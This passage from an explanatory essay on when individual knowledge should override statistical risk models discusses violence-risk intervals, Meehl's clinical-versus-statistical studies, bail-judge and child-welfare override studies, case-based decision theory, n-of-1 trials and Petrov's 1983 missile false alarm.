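This is an improvement, but the guarantee for each band depends on the audit model's estimates of reliability. Suppose the old model is truly unreliable for 10% of patients, and the audit model misclassifies 2% of all patients. The theorem then guarantees coverage of only 68% for the truly unreliable group, not 90%. This is a worst-case bound, so the actual coverage may be much higher. The method works without information about how the population has changed, but it requires correct answers from the new population, and the guarantee lapses if the population changes again.

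### The dispute over violence-risk scores

Confusing uncertainty about a risk with uncertainty about an outcome can affect what happens in court. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG) adds up points for facts about an offender and assigns him to one of nine categories, each with an observed rate of later violence. According to *Replicating the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide*, the VRAG's developers built it from the records of 618 mentally disordered offenders in Canada, and it is one of the tools of its kind that clinicians use most.

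Stephen Hart, Christine Michie and David Cooke argued in 2007 that tools for assessing the risk of violent reoffending are too imprecise for decisions about individuals. *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (Imrey and Dawid, 2015) describes their argument and rejects it. The data covered 608 violent offenders, of whom 192 committed another violent act after release. For the fifth risk category, Hart, Michie and Cooke gave 95% intervals of 27% to 44% for the group's risk and 3% to 91% for an individual's risk. They concluded that such wide margins of error for individuals made the results "virtually meaningless".

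Both intervals come from a standard formula for estimating a proportion from a sample. A rate of 35% in a sample of about 120 people gives the group interval. The same rate with a sample size of one gives 3% to 91%, which appears to be the source of the individual interval. But the estimate of 35% didn't come from one person. For a fair coin, a rate of 50% with a sample size of one gives an interval of 5% to 95% for the chance of heads, although we know that the chance is 50%.

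More data would never narrow such an interval, because its width does not depend on the size of the group. Hart and his co-authors examined a second tool, Static-99, with data on almost twice as many people, and found individual intervals of about the same width.

The real uncertainty is whether a particular offender will be violent again. For people with a 35% risk, a set of outcomes with 95% coverage has to include both violence and no violence. The same is true of the coin, and it doesn't show that anyone has estimated the risk badly. Imrey and Dawid point out that if the argument were valid, it would also count against statistical predictions in medicine, insurance and oil exploration.

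Part of the worry remains valid, because members of a group can have different risks. Imrey and Dawid define a group's risk as the average of its members' individual risks, so a category with a rate of 35% could contain people who each have a 35% risk, or equal numbers of people with risks of 10% and 60%. The group interval of 27% to 44% doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, and the records don't either, because each offender has only one outcome. The interval of 3% to 91% doesn't measure how much the members differ either. Measuring that requires a further fact that separates them, which brings back the problem of choosing a reference class.

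Several other researchers objected. Hanson and Howard argued in 2010 that individual intervals don't inform decision-makers about how accurate a risk assessment is. Hart and his co-authors partly conceded one point but rejected most of the criticism. Lawyers and psychologists kept citing the Hart group's argument against statistical risk assessment.

Imrey and Dawid take no position on whether courts should use these tools. There are better reasons to doubt the tools than the individual intervals. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* reviewed 50 studies of 10,460 people discharged from forensic psychiatric hospitals, and rated 49 of the studies at high risk of bias. In 41 of them, the only measure of performance was the AUC, which measures how well a tool ranks people, not whether its percentages are right. A tool that reported twice everyone's actual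 risk could have the same AUC as an accurate one. If a judge reads that an offender has a 35% risk, such a study can't establish whether about 35% of people with his score go on to commit violence.

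## When should knowledge of the individual case override the model?

A predicted risk of 35% is an average over people who look alike in the records, and a judge or doctor may know something about one of them that isn't in the records. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the best-known example in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. A formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knew he had just broken his leg would disregard it.

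Fresh fractures are so rare that several hundred records of how people spent their evenings may not include one, so the formula can't take them into account. We don't need such records, because we already know how a broken leg limits a person. But Meehl also warned that people too often think they have found an exception like this. If they are allowed to override the formula whenever a case seems special, they will do so in many cases where the formula was right.

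An override is a human decision that departs from a model's recommendation. Suppose a model makes yes-or-no recommendations about 1,000 people. It is wrong about the ten who have a "broken leg" and right about 90% of the others. An official overrides it for all ten, but also for 90 of the others because their cases look unusual to her. She corrects 19 mistakes (the ten, plus nine of the 90) and makes 81 new ones. If a wrong yes and a wrong no are equally harmful, her overrides help overall only if the model was wrong in more than half of the cases she picked.

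### People against formulas

Meehl compared clinical prediction, in which a person weighs the facts, with statistical prediction, in which a formula or table combines them. Rufus Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reports that Meehl counted 16 to 20 studies, depending on which ones qualified, and that in all but one the statistical predictions were about as good as the clinician's or better. A later preface to Meehl's book cites a 2000 review by Grove and others that covered 136 studies. At most 5% of them found the person more accurate. The other 95% include ties, so the evidence shows that formulas are rarely less accurate than people, not that they are usually more accurate.

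Many of these comparisons gave the person and the formula the same facts. A clinician with no extra information can't notice a broken leg, so these studies tested only how well people combine facts, and it isn't surprising that arithmetic does this better.

But the objection doesn't apply to every study. In one study from Meehl's book, a clerk predicted the first-term grades of 162 students at the University of Minnesota from their rank at school and an aptitude test score. Counsellors had both of these, several other test results and an eight-page form, and they interviewed each student. Among the men, the correlation between predicted and actual grades was 0.45 for the clerk and 0.35 for the counsellors. Among the women, it was 0.70 and 0.69. The differences could easily be due to chance, but the extra information didn't make the counsellors more accurate than the clerk.

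Another study comes closer to testing overrides. Fourteen counsellors predicted the grades of 543 new students after interviews of 45 minutes to an hour. Eleven were less accurate than a formula that used only two numbers, and the other three beat it only by amounts that chance could explain. When counsellors knew the formula's prediction before making their own, they tended to do worse than the formula alone, although this result was of borderline statistical significance.

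These studies are good evidence against adjusting the formula a little for everyone, but weaker evidence against overriding it because of a rare, decisive fact. If one student in 100 had left the university the week before, a counsellor aware of this would be right to override the formula for that student, but correcting one case in 100 would hardly change her average error.

People may be more useful for observing a case than for combining their observations into a prediction. In another study that Meehl describes, experienced readers rated specific features of clients' first interviews. A crude formula that combined their ratings had a correlation of 0.52 with the clients' later progress in 47 new cases. The same readers' overall predictions from the same interviews were no better than chance. In a later synthesis of this research, Ægisdóttir (2006) notes that developers can turn a clinician's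 perceptions into numbers and use them in a statistical model.

Meehl also recognized that averages might hide a few clinicians who consistently beat the formula, since only five of his studies gave results for each clinician separately. He thought it would take a long-term study to tell their skill from luck.

### How strong must the evidence be?

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a new fact points to an outcome. If x stands for everything the model has already used, then

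likelihood ratio = Pr(fact | outcome, x) / Pr(fact | no outcome, x)

As with the positive test results in winter and summer, multiplying the model's odds by this ratio gives the new odds.

Suppose a model gives a patient a 10% risk, which is odds of 1:9. If a new fact about the patient is 50 times as likely among patients who go on to have the outcome as among those who don't, the odds become 50:9, a risk of 85%. If it is only 1.5 times as likely, the odds become 1.5:9, a risk of 14%.

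| Likelihood ratio | Model's risk: 1% | Model's risk: 10% | Model's risk: 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.5% | 14% | 50% |
| 5 | 5% | 36% | 77% |
| 50 | 34% | 85% | 97% |

If the doctor treats patients whose risk is above some threshold t, and the model gives a lower risk p, the fact justifies an override only if

likelihood ratio > [t / (1 − t)] ÷ [p / (1 − p)]

If the model's risk estimate is 10% and the threshold for treatment is 50%, a fact about the individual case must have a likelihood ratio above 9 to change the decision. If the threshold is 12%, a ratio of 1.3 is enough. But near the threshold, treating and not treating have almost the same expected value, so a weak fact can change the decision without changing the expected outcome much.

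The same calculation works for facts that make an outcome less likely. If the formula gives the man a 90% chance of going to the cinema, and a fresh fracture is 100 times as common among people who stay at home as among people who go, the odds that he goes fall from 9:1 to 9:100, a chance of about 8%.

People can mistake a weak warning sign for a broken leg if they consider only the top half of the ratio, which is how common the sign is among people who have the outcome. Suppose 30% of defendants who miss their court date have no telephone, but neither do 25% of those who turn up. The ratio is 1.2, so learning that a defendant has no telephone raises a 10% risk only to about 12%.

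### Counting a fact twice

A fact may also be strong evidence but already be included in the model's estimate, so adjusting for it counts it twice. Suppose a model that ignored a man's criminal record would give him a 10% risk of reoffending, or odds of 1:9, and that a long record is three times as common among people who reoffend as among those who don't. His long record raises the odds to 3:9, so the model reports a risk of 25%. If a judge then raises that figure because of his long record, she multiplies the odds by three again and gets 9:9, or 50%.

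Most cases are less obvious because the new fact partly overlaps with the model's inputs. Suppose the model uses age and criminal record but not employment. Unemployment may be twice as common among people who reoffend as among those who don't, but only 1.1 times as common among people of the same age with similar records. A judge who uses the ratio of 2 will raise the estimate of the man's risk from 25% to 40%, when the right figure is 27%. This is why x appears in both halves of the ratio. Judges seldom have figures for people with the same inputs, but they can ask whether a fact would still be news to someone who had seen everything the model used.

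New facts can overlap with each other too. A man who has lost his job may also be behind on his rent, and multiplying by a separate ratio for each fact would count much of the same evidence twice.

### Bail judges and a risk score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases and 62 bail judges in a large city in the eastern United States between 2016 and 2020. The judges decide whether defendants go free before trial. By law, they are supposed to release most people and consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. An algorithm gives each defendant scores from 1 to 6 and recommends detention for those with the highest score for new arrests. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

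Measuring whether these overrides helped is difficult because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. The algorithm would have released some of the people judges detained, so its misconduct rate depends partly on how they would have behaved.

Angelova and colleagues solved this problem using the court's rota. The judges rotated through shifts, so which judge a defendant got was close to random among people arrested at the same time and place. Each judge therefore saw a similar mix of defendants.

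If a judge released every defendant with a score below some cutoff, the misconduct rate among them would be the rate for the whole group. Because of the random assignment, that rate would also hold for other judges' defendants with scores below the cutoff. Where no judge released everyone in the group, the researchers extrapolated from the pattern across judges. For example, if the rate is 12% for judges who release 80% of the group and 13% for judges who release 90%, a straight line through these points gives 14% for releasing everyone.

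The researchers repeated this for different cutoffs to get the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge didn't look better or worse merely for being strict or lenient. For example, they compared a judge who released 85% of defendants with a rule that released the 85% with the lowest scores.

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. A rough estimate is that 69% did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release, with a 95% interval from about 42% to 97%. The 2.4 points and the 69% come from the 2023 working paper. Angelova and colleagues published the study as *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*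 in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025, and its abstract gives the same 90% and 10% and still describes most judges' overrides as no better than random.

Releasing everyone would have lowered the misconduct rate among released defendants from 15.9% to an estimated 14.7%. The number of incidents would still have risen, from about 13 to 15 per 100 defendants, because more people would have been free to commit them.

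The study's result depends mainly on the random assignment. Without it, the data would be compatible with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm. The result doesn't depend much on the straight lines. When the researchers extended the pattern only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best case for the judges beyond that, at least 87% still did worse. Different priorities don't seem to explain the result either. When the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse.

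The judges had little opportunity to discover a broken leg, because they generally made up their minds from a written report before the hearing. The hearing usually lasted less than five minutes, and they typically asked the defendant no questions. An official who spends an hour on each case might do better, although the counsellors who interviewed students for that long did not.

### What the better judges did differently

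The study also partly answers Meehl's question about skill and luck. Angelova and colleagues measured each judge's performance separately in the first and second halves of her cases. After they allowed for statistical noise, the correlation between the two was 0.64, so some judges really are better than others. Years of experience, political party and a law degree didn't predict which ones. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges.

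The researchers counted a judge as better than the algorithm unless there was at least a 90% probability that she did worse. This test is lenient, so the group counted as better probably includes some judges who did slightly worse. The group still lowered misconduct by 1.5 points compared with the algorithm, while the other judges raised it by 3.5 points.

The better judges and the others overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar risk scores and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The researchers then trained a separate model to imitate each group's decisions using only the algorithm's inputs. The two models performed almost identically, and slightly worse than the algorithm. The better judges outperformed the model of their decisions, while the others did worse than theirs, so the difference in the judges' performance probably came from how they used facts outside the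 algorithm's inputs.

The weaker judges were less willing than the better ones to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were more willing to release people whose reports noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to others, although such factors did predict misconduct.

The weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After they heard the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while free before trial, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' rate hardly changed. Across all the judges, misconduct among released defendants didn't noticeably improve, so the additional people detained don't seem to have been especially risky.

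In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones said they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug or alcohol problems, and finances when deciding whether to require money for release, and less weight to demographic facts, mainly race. These answers fit the court data, but the sample is small and people may not describe their own reasons accurately.

The better judges may also owe part of their success to the conditions they set. They were 9 points more likely to impose conditions about drugs and alcohol and 13 points more likely to require supervision. If treatment or supervision keeps people out of trouble, some of their advantage comes from changing what defendants do rather than predicting it better. That would still be a good reason to let them decide, but it wouldn't show that they can spot exceptions.

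### When the score itself is wrong

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022) studied overrides at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Hotline workers take calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide whether the county should investigate. In 2016 the county gave them a tool that turns administrative records into a risk score from 1 to 20. If the tool predicts a high enough risk that a child will be removed from home, a worker needs a supervisor's approval to decline an investigation.

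The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zero, for example for a count of earlier events, so the workers had seen the wrong score in some cases. The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had seen and done.

After the county introduced the tool, workers' decisions generally moved closer to its scores. But the workers were less likely to follow a score that the fault had distorted, and they overrode most such scores appropriately. In particular, they tended to investigate when the displayed score was too low. They did worse where they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from the tool, and showed a slight automation bias, a tendency to follow a recommendation despite available evidence against it. The gaps between racial and economic groups were also smaller under the workers' decisions than they would have been under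 the tool alone.

The hotline and bail studies measure different things, so their results need not conflict. Angelova and colleagues compared judges with a working algorithm, using what defendants later did as the standard. Fogliato and colleagues asked whether hotline workers noticed when a tool was broken, using the score it should have shown as the standard. Workers could do well by that second standard without predicting harm to children any better than the correct score did.

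The hotline workers also had better information. They had heard the call, and they could look up the records that the faulty queries had misread. A worker who can see five earlier reports has good reason to distrust a score calculated as if there were none. However, the fault was often mild, so the study is weaker evidence of what workers would do if a tool were badly wrong.

People sometimes catch such errors in one direction but not the other. Fogliato and colleagues cite a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations containing human errors. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too harsh, but they became more lenient when a recommendation for a violent offence was mistakenly too low.

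People may also pay attention to a score only when it is extreme. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range. If a fault turns a very high score into a middling one, caseworkers like these might not override it, because they would disregard it anyway.

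### Doctors and guidelines

The medical evidence that Angelova and colleagues summarise is also mixed, and much of it concerns treatment guidelines, which are usually simpler than a trained model. Abaluck and others found in 2021 that measurable differences in how patients respond to treatment didn't justify most departures from the guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Many doctors' decisions were no better than random. In 2022, Finkelstein and others found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other people, perhaps because they know more. This is weaker evidence for overriding, because it doesn't show that they chose better.

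In a 2023 experiment by Agarwal and others, an algorithm's predictions made radiologists more likely on average to decide correctly only when the radiologists also had contextual information. This fits the hotline study, in which people had their own information to weigh against the score.

Doctors can overreact to a recent bad case, just as the weaker judges did. Singh found in 2021 that after a complication in a vaginal or caesarean delivery, doctors were more likely to use the other method for their next patient, and patients did worse as a result. The previous patient's complication is not a fact about the next patient, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

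### When to allow an override

These studies support allowing overrides under four conditions, although none of them tested such a rule.

- The fact is decisive. It has to be strong enough to move the risk well past the threshold, even if the official has overestimated its strength. If she thinks the likelihood ratio is 50 and it is really 20, a 10% risk still rises to 69%. If she thinks it is 3 and it is really 1.2, it rises only to 12%.
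- The model hasn't used it. If the model has used the fact but has the wrong value, as at the hotline, the best remedy is to correct the value and calculate the score again.
- Someone else can verify it. A colleague can check an X-ray of a broken leg, but not an impression that a defendant seemed sorry.
- The official records the override and her reason before anyone knows the outcome, and the organisation later compares her decisions with the model's.

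The last condition is the hardest to meet. If judges override a recommendation to detain, the court can see what the released defendants do, but if they override a recommendation to release, it can't see what the detained defendants would have done. A simple count of successes therefore covers only the first kind of override. Assigning cases to officials at random makes a fair comparison possible, and the bail court's assignments were close to random.

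An organisation needs many cases to tell whether one person does better than the model. The bail judges had about 600 cases each, of which about 500 ended in release. A misconduct rate of 16% among 500 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, which is more than the average gap of 2.4 points between the judges and the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues could estimate what share of judges did better than the algorithm, but most of their estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify which ones did. A court that wanted to let only the best judges override the algorithm would therefore have trouble choosing them.

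Records of why officials override the model may be useful sooner, because they pool cases from every official. If officials cite the same fact in 40 overrides in a year, the organisation can start collecting it for everyone and test whether it improves the model. Angelova and colleagues recommend adding the information that the better judges use to the algorithm. Once the fact is an input to the model, officials should no longer override the model because of it.

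## How can one decide about a case for which there are no adequate statistics?

An official who overrides a model can start from its estimate, but a couple hiring a nanny has no estimate to start from. They can't look up how often a particular candidate turns out to be careless or leaves at short notice, and they can't even list everything that might go wrong. Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *A Theory of Case-Based Decisions*, call this structural ignorance. It differs from risk, where people know the probabilities, and from ordinary uncertainty, where they can list the possibilities.

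The couple will probably reason from precedent, asking for references and giving more weight to those from families like their own. In other situations, people can predict an outcome from its causes or run a small experiment on the individual.

### Reasoning from precedent

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1995), in *Case-Based Decision Theory*, put this kind of reasoning into a formula. A case consists of a problem q, an act a that someone chose, and its result r. Someone who faces a new problem p gives each possible act the score

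U(a) = Σ s(p, q) × u(r)

The sum covers all remembered cases in which someone chose act a. The similarity s(p, q) is a number from 0 to 1, and u(r) measures how good the result was. A positive u(r) means the result was satisfactory and a negative one means it was not, so zero represents the person's aspiration level.

Suppose a doctor is choosing between surgery and a drug for a patient with a rare tumour and a weak heart. She has never treated anyone with both conditions, but she remembers four patients.

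| Patient | Treatment | Resembles the new patient in | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Surgery | Tumour | +8 |
| 2 | Surgery | Weak heart | −6 |
| 3 | Drug | Tumour | +2 |
| 4 | Drug | Weak heart | +3 |

She thinks the heart matters more, so she gives the patients with a weak heart a similarity of 0.7 and those with the same tumour 0.3. Surgery scores 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × (−6) = −1.8. The drug scores 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 3 = 2.7, so she chooses the drug.

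A treatment that nobody has tried scores zero, because there are no past results to add up. If the doctor raised her aspiration level by three points, the drug's score would drop to −0.3 and surgery's to −4.8, and she would choose an untried treatment over both. She would do so only because she was dissatisfied with the known treatments, since she has no evidence that the new one works. *Act similarity in case-based decision theory* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1997) therefore extends the theory so that an untried act can take part of its score from similar acts. For example, someone considering a flat they have never lived in can draw on their experience of another flat in the same neighbourhood.

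### Is this just another average?

The two similarities for each treatment add up to 1, so each score in the example is a weighted average of two results. One could object that the doctor is doing what a statistical model does, but with a tiny sample. The formula has the same form as the radial basis function network, which sums bump-shaped functions centred on its training examples.

Gilboa and Schmeidler accept much of this. Their book includes a version that divides each score by the total similarity, and they say it can amount to gathering statistics. This average can favour a different act from the undivided sum. Suppose one act gave a result of 1 in each of ten cases, another gave 4 in each of two, and all twelve cases are equally similar to the new one. The sum favours the first act by 10 to 8, while the average favours the second by 4 to 1. The average seems more sensible here, although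 the sum also favours the second act if the aspiration level rises to 2.

But the average has a worse fault when there is hardly any precedent. If the only known case has a similarity of 0.001 and a result of 8, the average is still 8, as if the case were a perfect match. The sum is 0.008, almost the same as the score of an untried act.

The more serious objection is that the answer depends on the similarities, which come from the doctor's own judgement. A colleague who thinks the tumour matters more would swap the two numbers. Surgery would then score 3.8 and the drug 2.3, so he would operate, although he agrees with her about all four patients. They could estimate how much each feature matters if they had thousands of patients, but with only four they have to know it already.

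Gilboa and Schmeidler treat similarity as subjective and derive it from a person's own choices. Their theory can therefore describe how each doctor decides, but it can't show which one is right. They give an example from the 1990s, when President Clinton was considering sending troops to Bosnia. Supporters of intervention compared Bosnia with the Gulf War, another local conflict after the Cold War, and opponents compared it with Vietnam.

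More cases don't necessarily solve the problem. *Perception of probabilities in situations of risk* (2010) finds that people will learn the true probabilities if they judge similarity more strictly as they remember more cases, but will stay biased if they keep the same standard.

The doctor can defend her numbers if she knows what caused the earlier results. If the second patient did badly because his heart couldn't cope with the anaesthetic, a weak heart matters a great deal for surgery and perhaps very little for the drug. But then she is relying on what she knows about causes, and the four cases add little.

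### Reasoning from causes

Sometimes knowing the causes is enough to decide, even without a similar past case. In another of Gilboa and Schmeidler's examples, Jane takes road A to the airport and learns on the way that road B is closed. She has never tried road B, but she knows it would have made her late. Gilboa and Schmeidler treat this as a hypothetical case that she can add to her memory. *Theories and Cases in Decisions under Uncertainty* (Gilboa, Minardi and Samuelson, 2020) presents a later model that gives weight both to theories about what causes events and to similar past cases.

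Causes can also give a numerical answer. Suppose a drug leaves the body only through the kidneys, and a patient's kidneys work at a quarter of the normal rate. When someone takes a drug regularly, its level in the blood settles at

level = dose per hour / clearance

where clearance is the volume of blood from which the body removes the drug each hour. With a quarter of the normal clearance, the usual dose would produce four times the usual level, so the patient needs a quarter of the dose. His doctor can work this out even if no trial has included anyone like him. Physics-based weather forecasts have the same advantage, since they calculate from physical laws and don't need an earlier storm of the same strength.

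The calculation fails if it leaves out a cause. Suppose the liver normally removes half of the drug and still works well in this patient. His total clearance is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625 of normal, and a quarter of the dose produces only 0.25/0.625, or 40%, of the usual level, so he would get too little of the drug.

Knowing every cause may not be enough either, if some of them work against each other. A wider road carries more cars per hour but also attracts more drivers, so someone has to measure both effects to know whether journeys will be faster. Long chains of reasoning are also easy to get wrong. If an argument depends on five steps, and each has an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only 59%.

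### Testing on one patient

Some patients can supply the missing statistics themselves. In an n-of-1 trial, one patient alternates between two treatments, or between a treatment and a placebo, and records the results in each period. Doctors and patients already often try one treatment and then another. According to *Application of n-of-1 treatment trials in schizophrenia*, an n-of-1 trial makes this less prone to bias by balancing the order of the treatments, hiding which one the patient is taking where possible, and measuring the results systematically.

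Suppose a woman with a chronically dry mouth tests a drug for ten weeks, divided into five pairs. In each pair, she takes the drug for one week and a placebo for the other. A pharmacist tosses a coin to decide the order, which neither the woman nor her doctor knows. The woman rates her symptoms from 0 to 10, where 10 is the worst.

| Pair | Placebo week | Drug week | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
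| 1 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 5 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The average improvement is 2.4 points, with a 95% interval of about 1.0 to 3.8. If the drug made no difference, the chance that it would do better in all five pairs would be at most 1 in 32. With only three pairs, that chance could be as high as 1 in 8, which is why the patient has to repeat the comparison.

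The ratings are invented, but *Do pilocarpine drops help dry mouth in palliative care patients* sets out a real plan for such trials in people with advanced illness. It gives four conditions:

- The drug leaves the body quickly. Otherwise it may still be working in the placebo week, which would make it look less effective than it is.
- It has no lasting effect on the symptom after it has left the body. If it cured the patient in the first week, there would be nothing left to compare.
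- People respond to it differently. If everyone responded in the same way, the average from an ordinary trial would be enough.
- The symptom keeps coming back and matters to the patient's quality of life.

The illness should also be fairly stable. *N of 1 trials and the optimal individualisation of drug treatments* rules out acute or rapidly progressing diseases. The method can work for migraines or seizures, but each period must be long enough for an attack to occur.

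These trials are especially useful for patients whom large trials often exclude, such as children, the elderly and people with rare diseases. *N-of-1 trials* notes that doctors treating these patients might otherwise have to rely on biological plausibility, observational studies or anecdotes. *Exploring the Potential for Collaborative Use of an App-Based Platform* reports that the Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine counts such trials as "level 1" evidence on whether a treatment helps a particular patient.

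The result is still an average, but over one person's weeks. The woman therefore doesn't have to decide which other patients she resembles, though she must assume that later weeks will be like the ones she tested. The man with the tumour can't use the method, because a surgeon can't undo an operation to find out how he would have done on the drug.

### Petrov and the five missiles

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, had to judge a missile warning when he could neither run an experiment nor look up earlier cases. He was in charge of a bunker near Moscow where officers checked warnings from satellites that watched American missile bases. Shortly after midnight, the system reported an American missile launch, then four more. According to BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, which is based on an interview with him 30 years later, the computers rated the alert's reliability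 as "highest". A warning had to pass 28 or 29 checks.

Petrov doubted the alert for several reasons. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) reports that he believed the United States would start a nuclear war only with a massive attack, so five missiles made no sense to him. According to RFE/RL, he also didn't fully trust the new system, and ground-based radars hadn't confirmed the launches. He told the BBC that he was also suspicious because the alert was so strong and clear. He phoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction, though he later put the odds that he was right at 50-50. After 23 minutes nothing had happened, and he knew that he had been right.

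The number of missiles was probably his best evidence. A real attack would be unlikely to start with only five, while a false alarm could easily show five, so seeing five was strong evidence of a false alarm. Nobody had statistics on nuclear attacks, so he had to judge this from how he thought a war would begin. The radars were less informative at first, because they would have shown nothing for the first several minutes even if the attack had been real. Forden and colleagues estimate that radar could give up to about 15 minutes' warning and the satellites about 30.

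The five launch reports also provided less evidence than five independent warnings would have, because they came from the same satellite. If the checks all used the same infrared signal, they too provided less evidence than independent checks would have.

South China Morning Post's *No Hollywood ending for the man who saved the world* reports that an official inquiry later concluded that sunlight reflected from the tops of clouds had set off the satellites' false alarm. Forden and colleagues reconstruct in detail how this could have happened, but present their account as a guess. The satellite viewed the missile bases at a very low angle, which the Soviets had chosen so that the atmosphere would absorb unwanted sunlight. But sunlight reflected from high clouds passes through less air, so the atmosphere absorbs less of it. Near the equinox, the sun, the clouds and the satellite could also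 line up so that the clouds acted like mirrors. If this is right, the designers made the same kind of mistake as the doctor who forgot about the liver.

PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* suggests this may have been the first such alignment since the system began operating. Earlier experience with the satellites might therefore have given no warning of the problem. Forden and colleagues think the Soviet Union responded by adding a satellite with a very different view of the bases, because sunlight couldn't dazzle both satellites at once.

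The warning system's designers had worked out how it should recognise a missile, rather than having it learn from examples. But it made a confident error under conditions they hadn't foreseen, and Petrov caught the error by using facts the computers didn't take into account.

Petrov's success doesn't show that officers should trust such reasoning. The United States has never launched a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union or Russia, so an officer who dismissed every alarm without thinking would also have a perfect record. It is also uncertain whether Petrov prevented a war, because he could not launch missiles and several levels of command above him would have assessed the alarm too.

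### When intuition deserves trust

Petrov admitted that he was never sure, but other people become very confident on weaker grounds. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Daniel Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training using interviews and field tests. He felt he knew each candidate and could predict how well they would do. Results from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but his confidence didn't weaken. He called such unjustified confidence the illusion of validity.

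Kahneman studied errors of judgement, while Gary Klein studied experts who make good decisions under pressure. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they compared their views and found that they mostly agreed. They explain that people's confidence often depends on how well their information fits together, even if the information is poor, so several weak facts that repeat each other can make someone very sure. This is especially dangerous when there are no statistics, because there may be little else to contradict a convincing story.

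Klein's fire commanders show that intuition can also be good. They usually think of only one plan, imagine carrying it out, and change it if they foresee a problem. They look for another plan only if they can't easily fix the first. In another study, nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could recognise dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive. At first they couldn't explain how, but interviews revealed the signs they were using, some of which weren't yet in the medical literature.

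Kahneman and Klein conclude that such skill requires an environment regular enough to provide reliable cues, and a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Fires and infections are fairly regular, and the people who deal with them soon find out whether they were right. Long-term political forecasting lacks the necessary regularity. In a study by Philip Tetlock, experts' forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers.

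Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions came true.

Unprecedented cases tend to fail the second condition, even when the world is regular. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters in a burning skyscraper whose supports had unexpected damage to their heat shielding. The laws of physics were the same as in any fire, but the firefighters had never had a chance to learn how such a building behaves. Petrov had no feedback from real attacks because none had ever happened.

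Experience with ordinary cases still helps, since experts can often tell that a case doesn't fit any familiar pattern. A doctor who notices this has good reason to search for the diagnosis more slowly and deliberately. But her success with ordinary patients is weak evidence that her first impression of this one is right. Kahneman and Klein point out that professionals are often skilled at some of their tasks and not at others, and that they find it hard to tell where their skill ends.

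Both authors see promise in a method Klein calls a premortem. Before carrying out a plan, the members of a team imagine that it has failed disastrously, and each spends two minutes writing down why. The idea is that people think of more criticisms when they treat the failure as certain. A premortem can't replace the missing feedback, but a colleague asked to imagine that the kidney patient's treatment had failed, and to explain why, might think of the liver.

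## What is owed to people whom the model does not fit?

Petrov and the kidney patient's doctor both had some reason to suspect that the case in front of them was unusual, but often nobody has such a reason. A bank's model may reject a woman who would have repaid her loan, because on paper she resembles people who didn't. Since she never gets the loan, she can't prove the model wrong. Cen and Raghavan argue that the bank still owed it to her to consider whether the model was suitable for her before acting on its recommendation. They propose this as a new legal right, the right to be an exception to a data-driven rule.

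### The argument

The argument has three premises.

1. Every rule learned from data has exceptions, because training minimises an average and people differ.
2. Nobody can usually tell in advance who the exceptions are. If the bank could, it would correct the rule for them.
3. The exceptions are not at fault. Slightly different training data, or a different measure of error, would have produced a rule with different exceptions.

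Cen and Raghavan conclude that a decision-maker shouldn't presume that the rule fits the person she is judging. The greater the possible harm, the more care she must take before applying the rule. A quick look may be enough when little is at stake, but when the possible harm is high, she should presume that the person is an exception until she has good enough reason to think otherwise.

The second premise seems to make this impossible, because a judge can't rule out that a defendant is an exception if nobody can identify the exceptions. But she can ask how much the model's data show about people like him, and how often the model is wrong about them. She can use the answers to decide how far to rely on the model, even if she never learns whether it was wrong about him.

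All three premises are also true of human rules of thumb. Cen and Raghavan treat data-driven rules differently mainly because those rules are applied at scale. If one employer wrongly rejects a good applicant, another may still hire her, because people make different mistakes. If most employers use the same model, they may all reject her. This reason is weaker for a model that only one hospital uses.

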